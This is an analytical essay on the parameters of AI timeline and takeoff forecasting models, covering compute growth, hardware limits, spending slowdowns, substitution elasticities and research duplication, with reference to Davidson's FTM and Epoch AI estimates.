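The forecasters of 2020 and 2023 thought they were in something like the slow setting. Davidson's long-run total of about 0.4 OOMs a year means that effective compute grows 2.5-fold annually. The 2025 update of the FTM, which used Epoch AI's measurements, put the actual figure at about 12-fold, or 1.1 OOMs. (Alexander's figures of 3.6 and 10.7, quoted earlier, come from a slightly different count.)

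Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated in November, reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year and FLOP/$ by 49% a year, which together give roughly the same fivefold growth. For algorithms, the table uses the threefold yearly gain that Alexander reports.

| OOMs a year | Davidson, 2023 | Recent measurements |
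|---|---|---|
| FLOP/$ | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Spending | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Algorithms | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| Total | 0.34 | 1.19 |
| Share from FLOP/$ | 29% | 15% |

Davidson's spending figure leaves out the temporary boost from a developer using a rising share of the world's chips, so the two spending figures are not quite comparable. Even so, hardware has improved faster than he assumed, while its share of total growth has halved. His two components other than hardware add up to 0.24 OOMs a year, close to the slow setting in the example, while the recent ones add up to 1.02, slightly above the fast setting. The doubling time of FLOP/$ mattered under the assumptions of 2023, when a one-year difference could move the date by about four years, but it has become unimportant because the other two components sped up.

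### Physical limits

Hardware can't keep improving forever, and where progress ends could affect a forecast that runs for decades. Davidson therefore included a limit on FLOP/$ in the FTM. As FLOP/$ rises towards the limit, r falls by the same amount with each OOM until it reaches zero. If chips are six OOMs below the limit and r is 2, then three OOMs later r is 1, and each further doubling of cumulative research yields one doubling of FLOP/$ instead of two. The FTM treats software the same way.

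Davidson found that capping FLOP/$ at 10²⁵ or higher doesn't significantly affect his results. Epoch AI estimated that the best hardware available in 2023 provided about 4×10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar over its working life, which is 7.4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) below 10²⁵. If FLOP/$ doubled every three years, it would rise by two OOMs in the roughly twenty years to Davidson's median date for full automation. With a cap of 10²⁵ and steadily growing research inputs, it would rise by 1.75 OOMs. That difference delays full automation by about half a year if effective compute grows by 0.5 OOMs a year.

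A much lower limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/$, only 2.4 OOMs above the 2023 level, would have a larger effect but still delay the milestone by only a little over a year. Hardware price-performance would improve by about 1.4 OOMs over twenty years instead of two, and spending and algorithms account for most of the growth needed to reach the milestone in either case. A limit would matter more in a slow forecast, where hardware has more years to approach it. It would also greatly affect how much computing power AI could build up after full automation, but not when the milestone arrives.

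Epoch AI's 2023 model has a nearer ceiling, a maximum gain of 250-fold from specialised chip designs. The researchers reasoned that Google's first TPU had been 15 to 30 times as fast as GPUs of its day that lacked such specialisation, and that designers would soon use up such improvements. At the model's median rate of about 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, specialisation would reach the ceiling after 24 years, well past 2029, the model's median date for transformative AI.

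### When spending slows down

Fast growth in spending makes the hardware rate unimportant, but spending can't grow 3.5-fold a year for long. *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 essay on LessWrong, examines what happens when that growth stops. It estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems grows about 160-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55-fold a year. Improvements in FLOP/$ contribute a factor of about 1.4 a year, and larger budgets supply the rest. Keeping up that pace would require a $140 billion training system in 2028, which the author thinks is borderline plausible, and a $770 billion one in 2030, which the author doesn't expect unless AI has crossed important capability thresholds by then.

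If budgets level off instead, the computing power of training systems grows only as fast as FLOP/$. That power would have grown about 2,000-fold in the six years to 2028. Another 2,000-fold increase, at 1.4-fold a year, would take about 22 years, until 2050.

In that situation, the arrival date depends almost entirely on the disputed hardware rate. Another 2,000-fold increase takes 25 years at 36% a year, the bottom of Epoch AI's current interval, and 15 years at 66%, the top.

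Commenters on the essay accepted the slowdown but questioned its size. Some expected Nvidia's profit margins to shrink once supply caught up with demand, which would make computing power cheaper even if the chips didn't improve. The author replied that margins make up at most about 60% of a system's cost, so removing them would shorten the 22 years by 2.8. Another commenter preferred to measure chip production instead of dollars, and estimated that the area of AI chips produced would still grow 1.3-fold a year and the performance per unit of area 1.2-fold. Together these give 1.56-fold annual growth in computing power, enough to shorten the 22 years to about 17.

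For anyone who can still use chips bought in earlier years, total computing power also keeps growing even if annual spending doesn't. Davidson's model includes this effect by adding each year's purchases to a stock. According to Epoch AI, the world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of the stock at the end of that year was new. If buyers had then spent the same amount each year on chips that improved by 49% annually, and retired none of the old ones, the stock would have doubled in the first year and grown about 1.7-fold in the second. Growth would have settled towards 1.49-fold a year only after several years.

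All of this concerns physical compute. Algorithms would presumably keep improving, but more slowly if their progress depends on compute for experiments, as *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker) assumes. The paper uses OpenAI's projections of its spending up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028, and assumes that FLOP/$ keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate. AI that can complete month-long software tasks half the time then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that can do so 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the simple trend suggests. The more demanding milestone is delayed longer because more of the progress towards it has to happen during the period of slow growth.

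The three authors didn't vary the hardware rate, but their model gives it an even larger role than *Slowdown After 2028* does. With algorithms improving by about 0.54 OOMs a year and training compute by 0.7, each OOM of compute growth in the model brings roughly 0.8 OOMs of algorithmic progress. If spending stopped growing, cheaper hardware would be the only remaining source of compute growth, and algorithmic progress would slow too. Covering 10 OOMs would then take 37 years if FLOP/$ doubled every two years and 56 years if it doubled every three.

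That is an extreme case, because it assumes that spending stalls at the start and that researchers can't find better algorithms without more computing power. The authors sketch a version of their model that includes human researchers, in which a compute slowdown reduces progress less if the number of researchers keeps growing. Progress would also take time to slow. One commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* guessed that the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve even if compute and hiring stopped growing at once.

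A more realistic path has a fast stretch followed by a slow one. Suppose a developer covers six of the 10 OOMs in the fast setting from the earlier example, then the other four in the slow setting. The forecasters who expect doubling times of two and three years now disagree by 2.2 years, and 1.9 of those come from the slow stretch. So the importance of hardware depends on how many OOMs remain when spending slows down. If the training requirement is low enough for developers to meet it before then, later hardware progress has no effect on the date.

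Some sources of rapid growth are approaching their limits. Epoch AI divides the growth of training compute since 2018 into faster chips (1.41-fold a year), more chips (1.69-fold) and longer training runs (1.53-fold). Runs longer than about nine months are probably uneconomic, and Epoch AI expects the largest runs to reach that length around 2027. Leading developers have also been taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, faster than the world total. If OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of that total and their computing power keeps growing a third faster than it does, they will hold about 80% within five years. After that they can grow only as fast as the whole industry, whose capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Sustaining fourfold growth would then require more than doubling that spending annually.

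Larger projects also take longer to build. A company can rent a few hundred GPUs almost immediately, but a very large data centre takes one to three years to build and a new chip factory takes four or five. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between planning a project and seeing whether it pays off. If investors wait for those results before committing more money, they would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035.

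Money doesn't seem to be the immediate obstacle. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt used to finance data centres and chips for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced its building plans. Lenders accepted the risk largely because Google and Broadcom, which profit from the sales, agreed to cover part of any losses. The large cloud companies have less financial room than they did. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

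Chip sales don't yet show whether the slowdown has begun. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull while buyers wait for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

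## How well automated work substitutes for human work

If spending on chips slows, AI could still speed up progress by doing research that people do now. How much this helps depends on the tasks that AI can't yet do. A laboratory with unlimited automated programming may still have to wait for someone to choose the next experiment. The elasticity of substitution measures how much such tasks limit the benefit of automating the rest, and Davidson based his value for it on evidence he considers only weakly relevant. The value he chose has little effect on the date of full automation, because the elasticity matters most when AI already does most of the work and little time remains before that date. It has a much larger effect on how fast AI improves afterwards.

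### The production function

A production function gives the output that a set of inputs yields. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, set out one that economists build from tasks. If Y_i is the amount of work done on task i, total output is

Y = (∫ Y_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

where the integral runs over all tasks. The parameter ρ sets how well extra work on one task makes up for a shortage on another. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). It stays the same however much of each input there is, so economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function.

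Suppose AI does a hundred times as much work as before on half of the tasks, while people do the same amount as before on the other half. If ρ is 1, the tasks are perfect substitutes and output rises about fiftyfold. If ρ is 0 (the Cobb-Douglas case), output rises tenfold. When ρ is negative, economists call the tasks complements. At −0.5, Davidson's best guess, output rises only 3.3-fold, and even unlimited AI work would raise it no more than fourfold. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, the increase shrinks to nothing, because output comes to depend entirely on the scarcest task.

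In practice, people whose tasks AI has taken over can move to tasks that it can't do. Trammell and Korinek allow for this by spreading workers evenly over the remaining tasks. Their derivation is for capital in general, but AI labour can take its place. If AI does a share x of the tasks with a total amount of work C, and L people do the rest,

Y = [x^(1−ρ) C^ρ + (1−x)^(1−ρ) L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, C^ρ shrinks towards zero as C grows. The AI term vanishes, and from then on only the human tasks limit output. Before automation, output was simply L, so automating a share x of the tasks can multiply it by at most

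1/(1−x)^(1 + 1/(−ρ))

Output also rises by a factor of at least 1/(1−x), whatever the value of ρ. Companies have no reason to automate a task unless AI can do at least as much of it as people did. Once it can, the same number of people can do more of each remaining task. If AI takes over half of the tasks, for example, people can do twice as much of the other half, so output at least doubles. Davidson's value for ρ allows up to another fourfold increase, for a total of up to eightfold.

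### Why the elasticity matters late

Davidson applies the same bounds to GDP and to the amount of research done per year. The table shows the bounds for three values of ρ.

| Share of tasks automated | Minimum boost | Maximum, ρ = −1 (σ = 0.5) | Maximum, ρ = −0.5 (σ = 0.67) | Maximum, ρ = −0.25 (σ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.29 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.95 | 3.05 |
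| 75% | 4 | 16 | 64 | 1,024 |

The value of ρ has little effect on the boost at 5% automation, but at 75% it can change the maximum boost by a factor of 64. Measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs), the maximum boost is the minimum boost multiplied by 1 + 1/(−ρ), which is 2 when ρ is −1 and 5 when ρ is −0.25. At 5% automation the minimum is only 0.02 OOMs, so these values of ρ give maximums of 0.04 and 0.1 OOMs. At 75% the minimum is 0.6 OOMs, and the maximums are 1.2 and 3 OOMs.

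In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson calculates when AI will add more to research growth than the growing number of human researchers does. He uses the simpler Cobb-Douglas version, in which AI adds growth equal to its share of tasks times the growth rate of effective compute. If effective compute grows 100% a year and human investment in software research grows 25%, AI becomes the larger source of growth when it does a quarter of the tasks. Bottlenecks raise this threshold, and Davidson suggests that about 35% is more realistic.

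He also uses ρ to account for some changes that a fixed list of tasks leaves out. A lower ρ can represent an economy that keeps inventing work AI can't do, which makes the human tasks more important. If AI makes whole new ways of working possible, a higher ρ can represent that. Evidence about today's tasks therefore wouldn't fully determine the right value of ρ.

One objection to the whole approach is that machines have already taken over most of what people did in 1700 without causing explosive growth. Davidson replies that the speed of automation matters as well as its extent. Under the formula, automating 90% of tasks multiplies output at least tenfold. A tenfold increase works out to growth of about 0.8% a year if it takes 300 years, and 26% a year if it takes ten.

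### From faster research to earlier dates

Davidson ran the FTM with and without automation to see how much automation shortens takeoff. The table gives the number of years from 20% to 100% automation in each case.

| Scenario | With AI automation | Without | Years saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, best guess | 3.7 | 16.5 | 12.8 |
| Medium, best guess | 5.0 | 14.0 | 9.0 |
| Long, best guess | 15.7 | 63.6 | 47.9 |
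| Medium, aggressive | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Medium, conservative | 27.0 | 46.5 | 19.5 |

In the medium scenario, takeoff lasts five years with automation, so weaker bottlenecks can't shorten it by more than five years. Removing the whole benefit of automation would lengthen it by nine years, and stronger bottlenecks must add less than that because automation still provides a boost of at least 1/(1−x) however low ρ is.

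A simple calculation gives a better idea of the effect of plausible values. Suppose the share of tasks that AI can do rises evenly with each OOM of effective compute, from 20% to 100%, and the journey takes 14 years without automation. Suppose also that automation multiplies the speed of progress by the full boost. If the boost is 1/(1−x)^n, the journey takes

14 × 0.8^n/(n+1) years

With the minimum boost (n = 1), that is 5.6 years. With the maximum boost, it is 3.0 years if ρ is −1, 1.8 years if ρ is −0.5, and 0.8 years if ρ is −0.25. Raising ρ from −1 to −0.25 changes the date of full automation by 2.2 years.

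The huge differences in the boost at 75% automation contribute almost nothing to the 2.2-year gap. In the calculation, going from 75% to 100% takes about a month at a ρ of −1 and about six hours at −0.25, so the larger boost saves at most a month. About 1.5 of the 2.2 years come from progress between 20% and 50% automation, where the boosts differ less but there is more time to save.

The six-hour figure is not a literal forecast, because the calculation assumes unlimited AI workers, no diminishing returns to research, and spending that speeds up along with software and hardware. In the FTM, research gets harder as it advances, and automation raises spending only by making the economy grow faster. This is probably why the FTM's five years are much closer to the 5.6 years of the minimum boost than to the 1.8 years of the maximum boost for Davidson's ρ.

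The comparison with Bio Anchors also limits how much ρ can matter. The six years that Davidson attributes to speed-ups before full automation include the minimum boost, so ρ accounts for only some of them. (The table shows nine years rather than six, probably because the FTM without automation has bottlenecks that Bio Anchors lacks.) All these figures are small next to the FTM's 37-year range for full automation, and the bottleneck parameter ranks only sixth in Davidson's list for takeoff speed.

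Epoch AI's GATE model also reinvests the proceeds of automation in chip factories. But in Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt found the model's 95th-percentile scenario much less aggressive than his own median, and he could not tell which inputs caused the difference.

The elasticity of substitution matters even less for an early milestone, such as AI that could automate 20% of the economy, than for full automation, because most progress before the early milestone comes from human investment. At Davidson's value of ρ, the maximum boost from automation stays below a factor of two until that milestone.

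But this assumes that AI automates research at about the same pace as everything else. The FTM makes research somewhat easier to automate. Davidson's example is AI that can do 40% of research tasks by the time it can do 20% of tasks in the economy. With 40% of research tasks automated, research speeds up by at most a factor of 2.8 if ρ is −1 and 12.9 if ρ is −0.25. The disputed value of ρ would then affect progress long before full automation.

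The elasticity also matters more if takeoff is long. In the long scenario, automation shortens takeoff by 48 years, so a value of ρ that removed a quarter of that benefit would add 12 years. The FTM assumes that people move to new tasks as soon as AI takes over their old ones. If moving takes time, as it might where AI replaces whole jobs, even the minimum boost comes later.

### Research labour and computing power

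Once AI can do every cognitive task, physical equipment replaces human work as the limit on output. In software research, the limit is computing power for experiments, for which the FTM has a separate elasticity. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI workers without extra equipment would raise GDP about sixfold and speed up hardware research about a hundredfold.

For software, researchers disagree about whether the two inputs are complements. With more thought, a laboratory can design better experiments, choose among them more carefully, and try ideas on a small scale first. But it still has to test the ideas, and some tests may need a lot of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that training new models and running AI researchers also take compute, and a shortage of compute for either could slow progress.

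Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of researchers and computing power for the research it wanted to do. Under that assumption,

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is their pay and r is the price of compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute and companies respond by doubling the compute they use per person, σ is 1. A stronger response means that compute replaces people more easily.

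This gave an elasticity of 2.58, or a ρ of about 0.6, which makes compute and labour good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then considered that researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest models, which take more compute as those models grow. When they replaced raw compute with the number of such experiments, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would make researchers and experiments perfect complements, meaning extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

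The results differ because one version uses the price of computing power and the other uses the price of a frontier experiment. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much of it that wages fell as a share of research costs, as one would expect if compute replaces labour easily. But training runs grew so fast that the price of a frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies spent a larger share of their money on experiments anyway, so they presumably can't easily do without them.

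Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and the staff numbers don't separate researchers from everyone else. The biggest gap is in research compute. Whitfill and Wu knew of only one reported ratio, from OpenAI in 2024, when the company spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute, and they applied it to every company and year. This fixes the number of frontier experiments by assumption, even though they wanted to estimate that number's effect, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong. The estimate based on raw compute uses better data, but adding the size of training runs to the regression changed the result, which shouldn't have happened if that version of the model were right.

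The difference matters greatly for an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. In Whitfill and Wu's model, such an explosion is plausible if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires each improvement to make the next proportional improvement easier to find. They think this is unlikely, because a constant number of human researchers could then already produce an explosion. Tadepalli's model, which also treats research tasks as complements, leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, so its conditions for an explosion may be too easy to meet.

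### The dispute over compute bottlenecks

Researchers at Epoch AI argued that a shortage of compute would stop such an explosion early. They had no good estimate for AI research, so they looked at other parts of the economy. One study of US manufacturing estimated the elasticity between labour and capital at 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. They concluded that, with that value, the explosion would end before algorithms had become ten times as efficient.

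Davidson reconstructed and criticised this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He used a CES function with equal weights on labour and compute. If compute stays fixed and cognitive labour grows without limit, software progress can speed up by a factor of at most 2^(1/(−ρ)), where ρ is the function's substitution parameter. This limit is about six for a ρ of −0.4, and ranges from roughly two to a hundred across the economists' estimates that Davidson had heard of (−1.2 to −0.15).

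He thinks the true limit is higher. Even a maximum of ten seems implausibly low to him, because unlimited, extremely capable researchers could, for example, improve every part of the software or stop unpromising experiments early. He bases this judgement partly on conversations with AI researchers, and he accepts that a sceptic could simply believe in a low limit.

He also questions the data. In studies of manufacturing and similar industries, the ratio of labour to capital often varies only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would increase cognitive labour by several orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that raising everyone at a company to the level of its best employee would make progress six times as fast. Estimates over longer periods also tend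 to find weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because companies need time to reorganise production around an input that has become plentiful, which automated researchers might do in days.

These are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figure, but most don't show what the right figure is. Davidson's most direct evidence about AI research concerns frontier experiments. Over the past decade, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of computing power, so the world can run far fewer experiments at that scale. If they were essential, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it hasn't. This counts against the perfect complements in Whitfill and Wu's frontier-experiments estimate. A milder bottleneck is still possible, because the number of researchers also grew and may have made up for some of the loss.

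Davidson settles on a value between −0.2 and 0 for the substitution parameter ρ. He says values in this range give similar results until cognitive labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude, but his formula supports this only for the first one or two. The table shows how much faster software progress becomes when labour grows and compute stays fixed.

| Increase in cognitive labour | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
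|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100-fold | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000-fold | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000-fold | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |

With ten times as much labour, even the manufacturing value for the elasticity between labour and compute gives three quarters of the speed-up that Davidson would get with no hard limit. With a thousand times as much, the speed-ups at the two ends of his own range already differ by a factor of three. Like the elasticity between tasks, this elasticity therefore has most of its effect after the arrival of AI that can do all cognitive work.

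Timeline models usually assume that compute will grow rather than stay fixed. In a CES function like Davidson's, doubling the compute doubles the limit on the pace of progress. The limit therefore keeps rising while companies buy more and better chips, which makes it less likely to delay full automation. The extra compute stops helping if progress depends on frontier-scale experiments and training runs grow as fast as research compute, because the number of experiments then stays the same. Growth in compute also helps less if spending on chips levels off, and the elasticity of substitution would then matter more than it does now.

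Davidson estimated a 10% to 40% chance of a software explosion despite these bottlenecks. He defined a software explosion as effective training compute growing by at least five orders of magnitude within a year, without more hardware. He wasn't sure whether he really disagreed with the researchers at Epoch AI.

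## How much research effort is lost to duplication

Even with plenty of computing power, a laboratory that doubles its staff rarely doubles its progress, because teams try the same ideas, some steps have to wait for others, and new staff take up experienced colleagues' time. Economists call this "stepping on toes". The FTM represents it with the parallelisation penalty λ, which ranks third among Davidson's inputs for takeoff speed. But λ has no effect on a forecast in which research effort grows steadily if the modeller fits the model to past progress.

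### The research model

The *Takeoff speeds report* uses what economists call a semi-endogenous growth model. Research drives progress, but progress only keeps up its pace if the research effort keeps growing. In its usual form,

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^φ

Here A is the level of a technology, such as FLOP/$ or software efficiency, R is the research effort per year, and δ is a constant. Doubling the pace of progress takes twice the effort if λ is 1 and four times the effort if λ is 0.5. The exponent φ sets how earlier discoveries affect later ones. When φ is below 1, as in Davidson's model, each further doubling of A takes more effort than the last.

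To solve the equation, move A to one side, which gives A^(−φ) dA = δ R^λ dt, and integrate. Let Q be the running total of R^λ over all the years so far, or the cumulative effective input. Then

A = constant × Q^r, where r = 1/(1 − φ)

Each doubling of Q therefore doubles the technology r times. If effort has been growing at a steady rate g_R, then R^λ grows at λg_R, and so does its running total. The technology grows at

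g_A = λ r g_R

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the same relation in different notation. Its "return to research", the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, equals Davidson's λr.

### Why λ cancels

Davidson estimated the returns to hardware research using inflation-adjusted spending on semiconductor research. Between 2006 and 2022, cumulative spending grew 5.4% a year, while the FLOP/$ of GPUs grew 28% a year. These rates compound continuously, so they are slightly lower than the usual annual figures. The ratio of the second rate to the first is 5.2.

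This ratio of 5 is an estimate of the product λr, so it doesn't determine λ or r separately. If researchers never duplicate work, λ is 1 and r is 5. If λ is 0.5, effective effort grew half as fast as spending. Chips improved by the same amount in either case, so each doubling of effective effort must have achieved twice as much, which makes r 10.

Davidson expects spending on chip research to grow 17% a year once investors wake up to AI's value. The two versions of the model then give

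- λ = 1, r = 5: 17% × 1 × 5 = 85% a year
- λ = 0.5, r = 10: 17% × 0.5 × 10 = 85% a year

The formula given earlier for future growth of FLOP/$ doesn't contain λ because the historical record already reflects the effort lost to duplication. If researchers keep duplicating work at the same rate, a forecaster doesn't need to know that rate.

Some errors in measuring research effort cancel in the same way. Davidson had figures for the growth of research inputs in three branches of machine learning, ranging from 20% a year in computer vision to 42% in work on graphs. He used the 20% figure to estimate the returns to software research and also based his forecast of future inputs on it. If he had used 42%, he would have estimated lower returns but probably also forecast faster growth in inputs.

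### When research effort suddenly grows faster

The cancellation requires steady growth, but Davidson forecasts that growth in chip research spending will rise from about 5% a year to 17%. FLOP/$ depends on the running total Q, which takes time to respond to this change, and takes longer when λ is low.

If effort has long been growing 5% a year and λ is 1, Q equals 20 years of work at the current rate. If λ is 0.5, Q equals 40 years, because the smaller efforts of the past count for more relative to today's. New work then takes longer to increase the total by a given percentage. The table applies the model to Davidson's figures, leaving out physical limits and any help from AI.

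| λ | Fitted r | Growth of FLOP/$ in year 10 | OOMs gained in 5 years | In 10 years | In 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 59% | 0.72 | 1.82 | 4.89 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 42% | 0.63 | 1.44 | 3.65 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 28% | 0.56 | 1.15 | 2.44 |
| Spending never speeds up | any | 25% | 0.54 | 1.09 | 2.17 |

Growth starts at 25% and rises towards 85% in each of the first three rows. Halving λ doubles the time growth takes to get halfway, from 8.7 years when λ is 1 to 17.4 years when λ is 0.5.

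The effect on the date of full automation depends on how much time is left when spending speeds up. In the FTM, investors raise their spending fairly late. Five years after that, hardware with a λ of 0.5 is 0.09 OOMs behind hardware with a λ of 1, which delays full automation by about two months if effective compute grows by 0.5 OOMs a year. After ten years the gap is 0.38 OOMs, a delay of nine months. Software adds little to the delay because Davidson expects the growth of its research inputs to rise only from 20% to 25%.

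Davidson worries that the FTM makes hardware respond too slowly, because it assumes that spending growth speeds up but spending never jumps. A jump would shorten the lag. If spending doubled overnight and then kept growing as before, FLOP/$ would eventually be 2⁵, or 32, times as high as without the jump. That figure depends only on λr, so if λr stays the same, a lower λ only spreads the gain over more years.

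Research effort surges most when AI takes over the research, and Davidson's rough figures for software show how much λ matters then. He guesses that 20,000 good researchers now double software efficiency about every two years. By the time AI can do all cognitive tasks, a further doubling might take 100 times as much work, but developers might be able to run 100 million AI researchers, 5,000 times the present number. With no duplication, the next doubling would be 50 times faster, taking about two weeks. With duplication, the speedup would be 50^λ instead of 50, so the doubling would take about three and a half months if λ is 0.5 and 16 months if λ is 0.1.

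This is why λ can rank third for takeoff speed and still drop out of a forecast that assumes steady growth. It also has some effect on the arrival date, because part of the surge comes before full automation. But the five-year delay mentioned earlier came from lowering λ to 0.1, the very bottom of the published estimates.

### Faster thinkers instead of more thinkers

Duplication comes from many people working at once, so it matters whether AI adds more researchers or faster ones. A hundred thousand AI systems thinking a thousand times as fast as people do as much thinking in a year as a hundred million at human speed. But there are far fewer of them to get in each other's way. In the model, the fast group's effective input is larger by a factor of

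1000^(1−λ)

If λ is 1, a small, fast group of AI researchers has no advantage over a crowd of them. At ⅔, roughly Davidson's best guess, the fast group's effective input is 10 times the crowd's, and at 0.5 it is 32 times the crowd's. A lower λ therefore makes the crowd less useful and increases the fast group's advantage.

Davidson multiplies the factor of 10 by 3 because AI systems need no sleep or leisure, and by 2 for better motivation. This makes them 60 times as productive in research as he would estimate from their number alone. He leaves out the factor of 10 for the production of goods, where he doubts that thinking speed matters much. The factor may also be less than 10 in software research if the AI systems spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

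The FTM includes the sixtyfold gain in its estimate of how much computing power an AI worker needs, which is separate from λ, so anyone who lowers λ should also raise that gain. Otherwise the test includes how a low λ hurts large groups but not how it helps fast ones.

### How well anyone knows λ and r

Economists have tried to estimate the exponents separately, and their results vary widely. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects estimates from studies of patents and national economies, not of AI. Estimates of the exponent on research effort, equivalent to λ, run from 0.10 to 0.85, and most are below 0.5. Estimates of the exponent on existing knowledge, equivalent to φ, run from 0.02 to 1.44. A φ of 0.02 makes r about 1, and a φ of 0.9 makes it 10. When φ is above 1, the formula for r no longer applies, because progress would accelerate even with a constant number of researchers.

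The product λr is easier to estimate, since it takes only two growth rates. These are Davidson's figures:

| Technology | Growth of output | Growth of research inputs | λr |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP/$, 1970–2008 | 61% | 8.5% | 7.1 |
| FLOP/$, 2008–2018 | 23% | 5.4% | 4.3 |
| FLOP/$ of GPUs, 2006–2022 | 28% | 5.4% | 5.2 |
| Training an image classifier, 2012–2020 | 52% | 20% | 2.6 |
| Median algorithm, a billion data points | 25% | 10% | 2.5 |
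| Median algorithm, a million data points | 14% | 10% | 1.4 |

The hardware estimates are fairly consistent, though all are far above the value of about a third that economists have found for the whole economy. The software estimates are less reliable. To measure the input to image classification, Davidson had to rely on counts of people publishing computer vision papers, adjusted for salaries. He then halved the result to 1.25, as Cotra had made a similar adjustment. In his simulations, he allows values from 0.8 to 5.

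Uncertainty about the returns to software research does affect the date. Davidson found that doubling these returns, from 1.25 to 2.5, brings full automation forward by about three years.

Dividing one growth rate by another may also be a poor way to estimate the returns to research. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of estimation methods, finds that this one overstates the returns in computer chess, probably by a lot. A more careful estimate for chess, which has the best data of any field in the survey, is 0.825, but the difference from 1 is not statistically significant. Above 1, AI researchers in Davidson's model could keep speeding up software progress without any more hardware. For whole economies, the survey finds only very weak evidence that the usual measure of research effort has any effect on productivity.

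Newer data on AI companies hasn't narrowed the range much. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists estimates of algorithmic progress at the frontier from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. They differ partly because some cover only the first stage of training and others cover the whole process. Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the total stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold. If staff make up a third of research effort and grow 2.5-fold a year, while computing power makes up the rest and grows as fast as the stock of chips, research effort grows about threefold a year. That puts λr between 0.8 and 2.1, a range that includes both Davidson's 1.25 and the threshold of 1.

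The inputs to that calculation are also rough. For example, nobody outside the companies knows how much computing power they use to run AI systems that help with research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks companies to publish that figure, along with their total research spending and the training compute of recent models.

Better data of this kind would improve the estimate of λr, but it wouldn't separate λ from r as long as effort grows steadily. Separating them would require measuring how quickly progress responds to an abrupt change in effort. Davidson's hardware data contains a little of this information, because growth in chip research spending slowed from about 10% a year to about 4%. This slowdown also makes the cancellation only approximate for hardware, even before any future surge.

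### Setting r without fitting it

All of this assumes that the modeller recalculates r whenever λ changes. Someone who keeps r at 5 and lowers λ from 1 to 0.5 gets FLOP/$ growth of 42.5% a year instead of 85%. But that r of 5 came from assuming no duplication, so it already includes the waste in the historical record, and lowering λ alone counts that waste twice.

Halving λ without refitting r can cause a large error. In Davidson's 2023 projections, hardware and software together add 0.24 OOMs of growth a year. Halving λ would cut that to 0.12 and reduce total growth from about 0.5 OOMs a year to 0.38. Covering the 11.5 OOMs between the largest training run of the time and his median requirement would then take 30 years instead of 23.

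*GATE* avoids this for its central values. It starts from an overall return of 1.25 for software, sets λ to 0.4, and divides the return by λ to get the remaining parameter, which is equivalent to an r of about 3.1. But its uncertainty range for that parameter spans about a factor of ten. With λ fixed at 0.4, the overall return would vary by the same factor, a wider range than Davidson's 0.8 to 5.

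A Monte Carlo analysis has the same problem if it draws λ and r independently. Many of the draws would combine values that don't fit past progress, and λ would seem to have a large effect on the date. A better method is to draw the product λr from the range that the data allows, draw λ separately, and divide by λ to get r. Independent draws make sense only if the modeller has evidence about r that doesn't come from the same growth rates, and nobody has much evidence of that kind for AI research.

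## The parameters METR removed from the AI Futures Model

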